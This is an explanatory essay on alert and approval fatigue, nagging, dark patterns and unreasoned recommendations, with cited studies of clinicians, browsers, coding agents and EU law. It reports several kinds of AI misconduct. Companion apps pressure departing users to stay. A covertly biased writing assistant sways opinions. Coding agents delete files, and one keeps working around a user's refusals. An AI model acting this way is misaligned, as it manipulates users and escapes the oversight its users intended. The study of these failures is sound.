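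The second experiment tested whether people act more safely, which brain activity does not show. Over three weeks, participants installed mobile apps and saw warnings about what the apps could access. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw ordinary ones, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*.

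People can't tell from a new colour whether a warning is true, so this difference is good evidence that habituation has an effect of its own. The animations may also have made the warnings seem more serious, but that would mainly explain more caution from the start, and Vance and colleagues found that caution also declined more slowly. Over months, people might get used to the variety too.

Habituation can keep people from noticing that a message is new. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. These experiments lasted a single session, but Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*,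 concluded from a five-day study that short sessions are a fair guide to longer ones.

Temple University (2017) also reported from this research that habituation is not necessarily bad, since the brain has no reason to give everything its full attention. The doctor on the ward can ignore the fortieth warning about potassium without losing anything, unless she closes a new warning along with it.

### One real alert in twelve

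Suppose the medication assistant moves to a ward where only 1% of orders are hazardous. It still flags 90% of the hazardous orders, but now also flags 10% of the safe ones. In 1,000 orders, it raises 9 true alerts (90% of 10) and 99 false ones (10% of 990). One alert in twelve is real, compared with about one in four on the first ward.

A doctor who judges the alerts only by her own experience may think they are even less reliable than they are. If each alert has a one in twelve chance of being real, the chance that her first 20 are all false is (11/12)²⁰, or about 18%. A doctor who sees this happen might reasonably conclude that the assistant is useless.

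Yet a doctor who knows the true figure should probably keep reading. Reading an alert is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it is real, outweighs the time spent reading it. With a chance of one in twelve, the harm only has to outweigh the time it takes to read twelve alerts. At a minute each, the doctor would need 108 minutes to read all the alerts and would find nine hazardous orders, or one every 12 minutes. That is a good use of her time if the hazards are overdoses, but not if they are mild stomach upsets.

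Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that clinicians may instead act on alarms about as often as the alarms prove warranted. This works badly when the alerts look alike. If the doctor reads one alert in twelve, chosen at random, she reads nine of the 108. On average she finds 0.75 of the nine hazardous orders and misses 8.25.

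### What clinicians do with alerts

An older review cited by Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they go ahead despite the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that rates above 90% still occur and warns that false alerts can turn overriding into a habit.

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. In a typical year, each received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and hardly any of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the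 same patient within a year.

Each additional reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one reminder, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats with a 10% lower chance. At that rate, a clinician for whom 35% of reminders were repeats would accept about a third fewer than one for whom 16.5% were. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

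Repeated reminders may be linked to overrides partly because ignoring a reminder leads to more repeats. A vaccine reminder, for example, presumably comes back because nobody gave the vaccine the first time. Clinicians also tended to stick to their first answer. After overriding a patient's first reminder, they overrode later ones for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% after accepting the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

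The researchers also looked for signs that clinicians became habituated to particular reminders. They followed six new ones for at least six months each, expecting acceptance to peak early and then fall. This happened only with a flu vaccination reminder, probably because of patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. These results favour overload and uninformative alerts over habituation as explanations, but six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of others in the same system, so they may have habituated to the boxes before the new reminders arrived.

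Other evidence on whether people respond less to alerts over time is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical study, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found no lasting decline in the response to 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of these alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Such specific alerts may hold attention better than general ones.

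The painkiller alerts also show why an override need not be a mistake. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken a painkiller of this kind before, but only about 4% of the others (calculated by subtraction from the study's counts). A patient who has already taken such a drug without trouble is a reasonable exception, though some clinicians may have been renewing a prescription without much thought. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes the general point that an override is not the same as fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception.

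Recent reviews mostly find that alerts are a burden. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some hospital staff had switched alarms off because they found them exhausting. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes British research in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and busier shifts, which could explain part of the difference.

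Timing also affects whether clinicians read alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Most of the reminders in New York appeared at that moment. One interviewed clinician felt no fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. A hospital that surveyed staff about fatigue would therefore miss some of the people who ignore alerts most.

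Prescribers can also learn which kinds of alert they can ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, and warnings stopped 54%. The lowest level, reminders, appeared 52,146 times and stopped 517 prescriptions, or about 1%. The levels reflect how serious the problem is and how firmly the system treats it, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone. But a doctor who sees a hundred reminders for each one that changes a prescription has good reason to stop reading them.

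### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million security warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. They measured the share that people clicked through to reach the website anyway.

| Warning | Share clicked through | Are the warnings usually right? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software or a fraudulent site (both browsers) | 9–23% | Nearly always |
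| Website cannot prove its identity (Firefox) | 33% | Often false |
| Website cannot prove its identity (Chrome) | 70.2% | Often false |

When a site fails to prove its identity, someone may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site badly. People heeded warnings that were nearly always right much more than those that were often false, which is consistent with learning from experience.

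Both browsers warned about the same kind of problem, so false alarms cannot explain the gap between them. Firefox's warning took three clicks to get past, while Chrome's took only one. Firefox also saved a person's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who accepted a badly configured site and visited it ten times would see ten warnings in Chrome and one in Firefox. Part of Chrome's high figure may therefore come from people who examined the warning once and reasonably gave the same answer on later visits.

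People also consider what they know about a site. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings, and that the rate depended on their browsing history.

Earlier laboratory studies had found worse results, with most people clicking through almost any warning. Akhawe and Felt think this was partly because of the laboratory setting. In one study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they either felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords, who took more care because they had something to lose.

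### The 1,053 testers

AI agents have made approval requests much more common. This has increased approval fatigue, where people allow requests without examining them because there are so many. Anthropic published the largest experiment on approval fatigue in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default in Claude Code.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

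Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The table combines the two results and includes some counts calculated from Anthropic's.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had also reviewed every command, the tester and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. A person who saw far fewer requests might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

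Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have included more people who click through quickly. The result also fits both habituation and learning, because someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has grown used to the approval box and also has good reason to expect the next request to be harmless.

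Even near the beginning, before repetition could have had its full effect, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Some may have brought habits from their own work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

That assumption was correct. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own code was at risk. People using their own passwords ignored fewer bank warnings. If working on their own code reduced the testers' approvals of dangerous commands by the same proportion, they would still have approved about 59%. Nobody has shown that the proportion carries over, but the setting would need to have had a very large effect for the testers' performance to look good.

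Anthropic also makes the check that did so well, and it used the result to justify a change to its product. It does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same experiment. The comparison is incomplete without that number, because a useless check that blocked every command would also have stopped all 1,053 dangerous ones. The omission does not affect the finding that 910 people approved a dangerous command.

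### Damaged files

Many users stop agents from asking for approval at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips approval, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands it runs on their computer.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an erased drive, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers traced each report to one or more causes in the AI model, the software around it or the user's review.

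The user's review was a factor in 105 reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of requests users would otherwise face, which can reach hundreds in one session. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

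In 31 reports, the user got an approval request that did not show what the action would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Reading such a request more carefully would not have helped. Users who come to expect uninformative requests may also stop reading the informative ones.

Like the complaints on Reddit, these reports cannot show how often agents fail, nor do they show that skipping approval makes damage more likely. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without approval, although the reports cover 13 products and a longer period. Testing for an effect would require comparing damage in similar sessions with and without approval requests.

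### Are most requests simply harmless?

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests. Most requests are for things the user wants, such as running a test after the user asks the agent to fix a bug, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic, however, takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without thinking.

Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. A careful reviewer refuses 60% of the harmful requests and a careless one refuses 14%. Both refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. The careful reviewer then approves 96.4% of all requests and the careless one 96.9%. These figures are too close to tell the two reviewers apart, so the objection is right about the approval rate, which is almost useless for measuring how carefully people review.

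Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of single requests. This shows that they are willing to say no, but it doesn't show that they neglect the single requests. People have more to disagree with in a plan, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for changes.

A better test is how people respond to requests that the researcher knows are bad. The 1,053 testers failed it. In Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry did much better when supervising an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. In one version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions described in plain language. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them.

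The participants allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones. They clearly distinguished between the two, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the approvals that counted as failures may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Without that item, participants blocked 68% of the unnecessary actions. Only seven allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

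If only one in a hundred requests had been for an unnecessary action, and the same people had judged just as well, they would have approved about 94% of all requests and looked to an outsider like people who approve everything.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one group did so much better. Yan's participants saw 18 requests about familiar matters such as money and private messages, while the testers saw technical commands, sometimes more than 50. Neither group had anything of its own at stake, so the artificial setting alone cannot explain why the testers did worse. Even Yan's participants let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, after reading requests for only a few minutes.

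Some evidence from ordinary use also counts against the objection. Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety systems. Among those in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions are not typical, and people who chose the check may have been doing different work. But the harmful actions in the first group had all got past a procedure meant to let someone stop them.

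### Approval without trust

Some software learns from past approvals what it may do without asking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, question the underlying assumption that someone who has approved an action twenty times trusts the agent to do it. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission.

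A third of those 107 had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and only tested the result. More than half (57%) were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker. But an approval doesn't show whether someone acted out of trust, habit or lack of time, so approving twenty actions to meet a deadline on Friday doesn't mean that the person has agreed to let the agent do the same on Monday.

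In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. Nearly half believed that they read requests carefully, but the testers might well have said the same about themselves.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers mentioned earlier, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after the analysis accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. This suggests that approval doesn't reflect trust, since people who know of such problems would then approve less freely.

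Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. They may have expected to catch any problem in the finished code, but the code would look no different if the agent had read a password file and sent it elsewhere.

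Some people who stop approving each action are still supervising the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention if they can stop the agent in time.

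Refusing can also seem pointless. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Agents often look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, and people who have seen their refusals make no difference have another reason not to read the next request.

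## Repeated suggestions and requests that change what people choose

A repeated prompt can also cause trouble when people do read it. Suppose the medication assistant suggests moving a patient to a cheaper blood thinner. The doctor declines because the patient bled on that drug last year. The suggestion returns each time she places another order. On the ninth day, with two admissions waiting, she accepts it, though she has learned nothing new about the patient or the drug.

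### Nudges, hypernudges and nagging

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the narrower sense of the word, in which a nudge is a change in how options are presented that leaves them all open and is easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

In 2017 another legal scholar, Karen Yeung, introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software continually adjusts using data. For example, a navigation app can change its suggested route every few minutes as the driver and the traffic move, whereas a canteen shelf looks the same to everyone.

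In a study of manipulative interface design, Gray and colleagues (2018) used "nagging" to mean interruptions that repeatedly draw users away from what they are trying to do. One of their examples was an Instagram box that asked people to turn on notifications and offered only two buttons, "Not Now" and "OK". In a narrower sense, nagging means repeating a request after someone has declined it, so the box would count only when it reappeared after the user had chosen "Not Now".

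| | How it works | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Changes how a choice appears | The cheaper drug is at the top of the list |
| Hypernudge | Keeps adjusting the presentation to data about the person | The suggestion appears at the hour when this doctor most often agrees |
| Nagging | Repeats a request after a refusal | The suggestion returns with every order |
| Reminder | Brings back something the person already means to do | A message tells the doctor that a test she ordered is due |
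| Persuasion | Gives reasons | The screen shows a trial in which the cheaper drug caused fewer bleeds |
| Coercion | Removes the alternative or threatens a penalty | The doctor cannot order anything until she accepts |

Nagging comes closer to coercion as refusing takes more effort. If the doctor had to write a paragraph every time she declined, she could still refuse, but with thirty patients to see she might not feel that she had a choice.

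### Why asking again works

A yes ends the asking and a no does not. If a person has the same chance *p* of agreeing each time, and each answer is independent of the others, then

chance of at least one yes in *n* requests = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A person who has a 5% chance of agreeing to each request has about a 64% chance of agreeing at least once in 20 requests. She would refuse on 19 days out of 20, but the system can get her agreement without a new argument because it counts her first yes and ignores every no before it. If it used the majority of her 20 answers instead, it would almost always record a refusal.

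The 64% figure depends heavily on assuming that everyone is equally likely to agree. The first request might succeed 5% of the time for other reasons.

| Who agrees | First request | Within 20 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 5% chance each time | 5% | 64% |
| Half have a 10% chance each time, half never agree | 5% | 44% |
| One person in 20 always agrees, the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

Fixed differences between people can only lower the 64% figure, but it could rise if people become more willing to agree with each request. They have some reason to. If closing a box takes three seconds and the box appears twice a day, refusing for a year takes about 37 minutes, while accepting takes three seconds once. Someone who only slightly prefers to refuse might sensibly give in, and her agreement would then be weak evidence that she wants what she agreed to.

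Repetition can also affect what people believe. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated how true plausible statements seemed in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that familiar statements take less effort to process and so feel truer. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that the effect occurs even when people know enough to reject the statement. Half a point is a modest change, and these experiments used general-knowledge statements rather than requests, so they bear more on a claim that comes with a request, such as "this drug is equally safe", than on the request itself.

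### Making it harder to refuse

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested what happens when a screen makes refusal harder. Dark patterns are interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it difficult for them to express what they want. In a survey about privacy, the researchers offered American adults an identity theft protection plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the respondents believed their money was at stake, although nobody paid anything and the researchers told them so at the end.

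The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, the screen recommended accepting, and people who wanted to refuse had to click through to other options and choose wording that implied they did not care about their data. In the aggressive version, those who still refused had to go through more screens about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

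| Version | Accepted, among those who finished | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The gap between the two columns implies that about one in eight people who got the aggressive version left before the end. Even if they are counted as refusals, the aggressive version more than tripled acceptance. That version combined repeated screens with several other tactics, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from asking again.

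Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tried to separate the effects of such tactics in ordinary browsing. Their volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly varied the design of the boxes where websites ask permission to use cookies, small files that can track visitors. According to their preliminary results, people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. Hiding the other options behind one more click had the largest effect, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. This suggests that a little extra effort to refuse influences people more than a bright button does, and every repeated request adds such effort.

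### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps responded when a user tried to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this, which suggests that companies can avoid such replies.

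To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's reply, and participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Companion's reply | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
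| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Expresses surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" worked, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated, often politely, that they were leaving, so much of the extra "engagement" was people refusing a second time.

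The researchers required everyone in this experiment to say goodbye, and some participants may have been happy to keep talking. The results therefore show how strongly each reply holds people's attention, but not how often it overrides a real wish to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

To find out whether such tactics would drive users away, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to read one of these exchanges and rate, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after the claim to exist only for the user. It was 43 after the hint, which had kept people longest. The risk of losing users would therefore give a company little reason to abandon that tactic.

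### Assistants that keep offering words

A writing assistant can influence people without asking them for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. It offered a continuation about a second and a half after a writer paused.

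Writers whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. An assistant critical of social media shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction, so having an assistant can't alone explain the result.

Haste explains part of the assistant's influence, which was greatest on people who finished in under 160 seconds. But it also influenced those who took four to six minutes. Writers composed 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words. Few noticed that it was biased. Only 10% of those who shared its opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

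The change in opinion was small by the usual statistical standards, and the researchers measured it within minutes, so it may not have lasted. They had also made the assistant as one-sided as they could. The assistant's influence appeared in the first sentence and stayed roughly constant, whereas one would expect it to grow if each additional suggestion wore people down a little more.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but its explanation fits the earlier results. The same explanation would apply to the doctor, who might judge every suggested drug fairly but never think of the one the assistant leaves out.

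Unrequested suggestions can also help. In *Need Help?* (2025), Valerie Chen and colleagues tested programming assistants with 65 participants. People got more done when the assistant made suggestions without being asked than when it waited for questions, but they liked it less when it interrupted more often.

### How large are nudge effects?

Many nudges are much gentler than these tactics, and researchers disagree about whether they usually work. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 estimates from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. At 0.43, about two-thirds of nudged people score above the average person who got no nudge, compared with half if nudges had no effect.

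The average is misleading if researchers mostly publish studies of nudges that worked. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this and got an average of 0.04. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data fitted a zero average about as well as a real effect, so the title doesn't mean that nudges were shown to have no average effect. The evidence against an average effect was stronger for nudges that provide information and for those that assist people, for example with reminders.

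Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that such corrections assume nudges' true effects lie symmetrically around the average. Published studies contain many positive effects and few negative ones, so this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Using its own method, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among the positive results, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls averages across such different studies meaningless.

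These positions are closer than they look, because on either account most nudges do little and a minority have a noticeable effect. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, which defends the correction, estimates that 21.5% of academic nudges have an effect above 0.3. The result also varies by subject. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour without payment, and concluded that the average benefit reported earlier may largely reflect publication bias.

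Better evidence comes from complete sets of trials, including unpublished ones. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyzes every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication. An extra 1.4 points is still worth having when a letter goes to a million people, because 14,000 more of them respond.

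The small figure is the average result of a government trial, so it offers little reassurance about software that repeats a request until people agree. The dark patterns that raised acceptance by 15 and 31 points worked partly by making refusal harder, so they hardly count as nudges under Thaler and Sunstein's definition.

### The argument from autonomy

Critics have long objected that nudges steer people without engaging their reasons, and repetition makes this objection stronger. People govern their own lives only if they can settle the questions that are theirs to decide. Someone who refuses a request has settled the question, at least until something relevant changes. A company that asks again without a new reason is treating her answer as an obstacle. If she eventually agrees because she is tired of refusing, her agreement does not reflect her judgement.

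Defenders of nudging argue that every choice must be presented in some way, which is a good defence of layout but not of repetition. A canteen must put one dish first, and a list of drugs must have an order, but an assistant can stay silent after the first refusal. Silence does favour one outcome, since some people who would have changed their minds never get another prompt. They can still reopen the question themselves if the option is easy to find.

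Reminders are harder for the critics to object to. A patient who forgets his tablets may set his phone to remind him every evening, and the fortieth reminder is as useful to him as the first. Repetition therefore can't be wrong in itself. It seems to matter whether the prompt serves a goal the person has adopted and whether he can stop it.

Following a user's earlier instructions can conflict with respecting her current ones. Suppose a smoker sets an app in the morning to warn her whenever she is near a tobacconist, then tells it to stop when she is standing outside one. If the app stops, it abandons her earlier plan, but if it continues, it is nagging her. She could avoid this by deciding in advance how to cancel the warnings, for instance by having any cancellation take effect the next day.

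People also change their minds for no reason that others can identify. A doctor can reasonably offer a flu vaccine again a year after a patient refuses it, and few patients would feel that she had ignored their answer. The argument from autonomy therefore supports limiting how often a system asks again more than it supports banning repeat requests completely.

*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* finds credible evidence that nudges are much weaker than their supporters thought. A single nudge is plausibly too weak to threaten anyone's autonomy, but even a request with a 5% chance of success can succeed if it is repeated enough. Repeated requests also take up the time of people who never give in.

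### Making a refusal last

The obvious remedy is to store the refusal and act on it. This requires a button that means no, which the Instagram box lacked, and a record of what the refusal covers. If the doctor rejects the cheaper drug because this patient bled on it, the assistant should stop suggesting it for him but can still suggest it for others. If she rejects it because his kidney test isn't back yet, the assistant should suggest it again when the result arrives. Asking for a reason in one click would distinguish the two cases, although it would make refusing a little more work.

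A limit on re-asking is simpler because it needs no judgement about reasons. The table shows its effect on a person who has just refused and has a 5% chance of agreeing each time they are asked.

| Shortest wait between requests | Requests in five years | Chance of at least one yes |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,825 | Nearly 100% |
| Four months | 15 | 54% |
| Six months | 10 | 40% |

Like the 64%, these figures assume that answers are independent and that people are equally persuadable. Even so, a limit evidently slows the process without stopping it. It also makes some people who would now welcome the offer wait or look for it.

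Letting people choose when they receive suggestions protects them from software that times its suggestions for moments when they are easily swayed. A hospital could hold all suggestions about cost for a weekly review, at a time the doctors choose. The nearest evidence is a study of phone notifications by Fitz and colleagues (2019), who randomly assigned 237 people in India to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day or not at all. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive and in a better mood. Those who got none felt more anxious, so removing every prompt was not the best policy. The participants did not choose their schedules, however, and people who choose their own might do better or might never change the default.

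### What European law limits

Since February 2024, Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has forbidden online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to decide freely. The article lists repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made among the practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines, but it does not ban such nagging outright.

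In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam applied the Act to a closely related practice. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed that was not based on their personal profile, but the apps later switched back to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to keep the feed users chose, and Meta said it would appeal.

Article 25 covers only platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would not apply to the hospital's assistant and probably not to a private conversation with a companion. It also excludes practices that EU data protection or consumer law already covers, including most cookie requests. The AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A single reply that delays someone's goodbye by 80 seconds is unlikely to cause such harm, but a pattern of such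 replies to a vulnerable person might.

Cookie requests may be the first to face a firm limit on re-asking. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that when a visitor refuses a request, the website must not repeat it "for the same purpose" for at least six months. The law firm Osborne Clarke found this convincing but noted that nobody yet knows how courts would read "the same purpose". For example, a website that was refused consent for advertising in January might ask about "personalised content" in February.

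EU governments agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) explains that it would shorten the wait to four months but is not yet law. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts a position, which is likely in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Some national authorities acted earlier. Italy's data protection authority, for example, has told websites since 2021 that they should normally wait at least six months before asking again.

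In a joint position, the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026) calls for changes that would loosen the six-month wait. It also opposes Article 88b of the Commission's proposal, which would require websites to respect a refusal sent automatically by the visitor's browser. Lewiatan argues that this would create new gatekeepers. The concern has some basis, because a few companies make most browsers.

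The waiting period applies to each website separately, so someone who refuses cookies on 100 websites and keeps visiting them could still receive 300 requests a year under the governments' version. With an automatic signal, one refusal could cover all 100. But the governments' text deletes Article 88b. In September, 19 civil society groups, businesses and academics had called on legislators to keep it, according to MLex's *Privacy, consumer groups call for end to cookie banners* (2026). One of them, European Digital Rights, had argued in a position paper (EDRi, 2026) that longer-lasting refusals were a legitimate aim but needed their own full legislative proposal.

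## Recommendations given without reasons

Making a doctor's refusal last helps her only if she had grounds for refusing. When the medication assistant makes a suggestion without a usable reason, she may have no grounds for accepting or refusing it, and either choice could be a mistake.

### Missing, unintelligible, uncheckable and false reasons

Suppose the assistant recommends halving a patient's antibiotic dose because his kidneys are clearing the drug too slowly. The assistant could leave the doctor without a usable reason in four ways.

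| Fault | What the screen shows | The doctor's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | "Halve the dose" | She does not know what to look at |
| Unintelligible reason | The weights of 40 variables | She cannot tell what they mean for this patient |
| Uncheckable reason | "Similar patients did better on half the dose" | She cannot see those patients' records |
| False reason | "Kidney function 28", when the latest test gave 75 | She is misled unless she opens the test |

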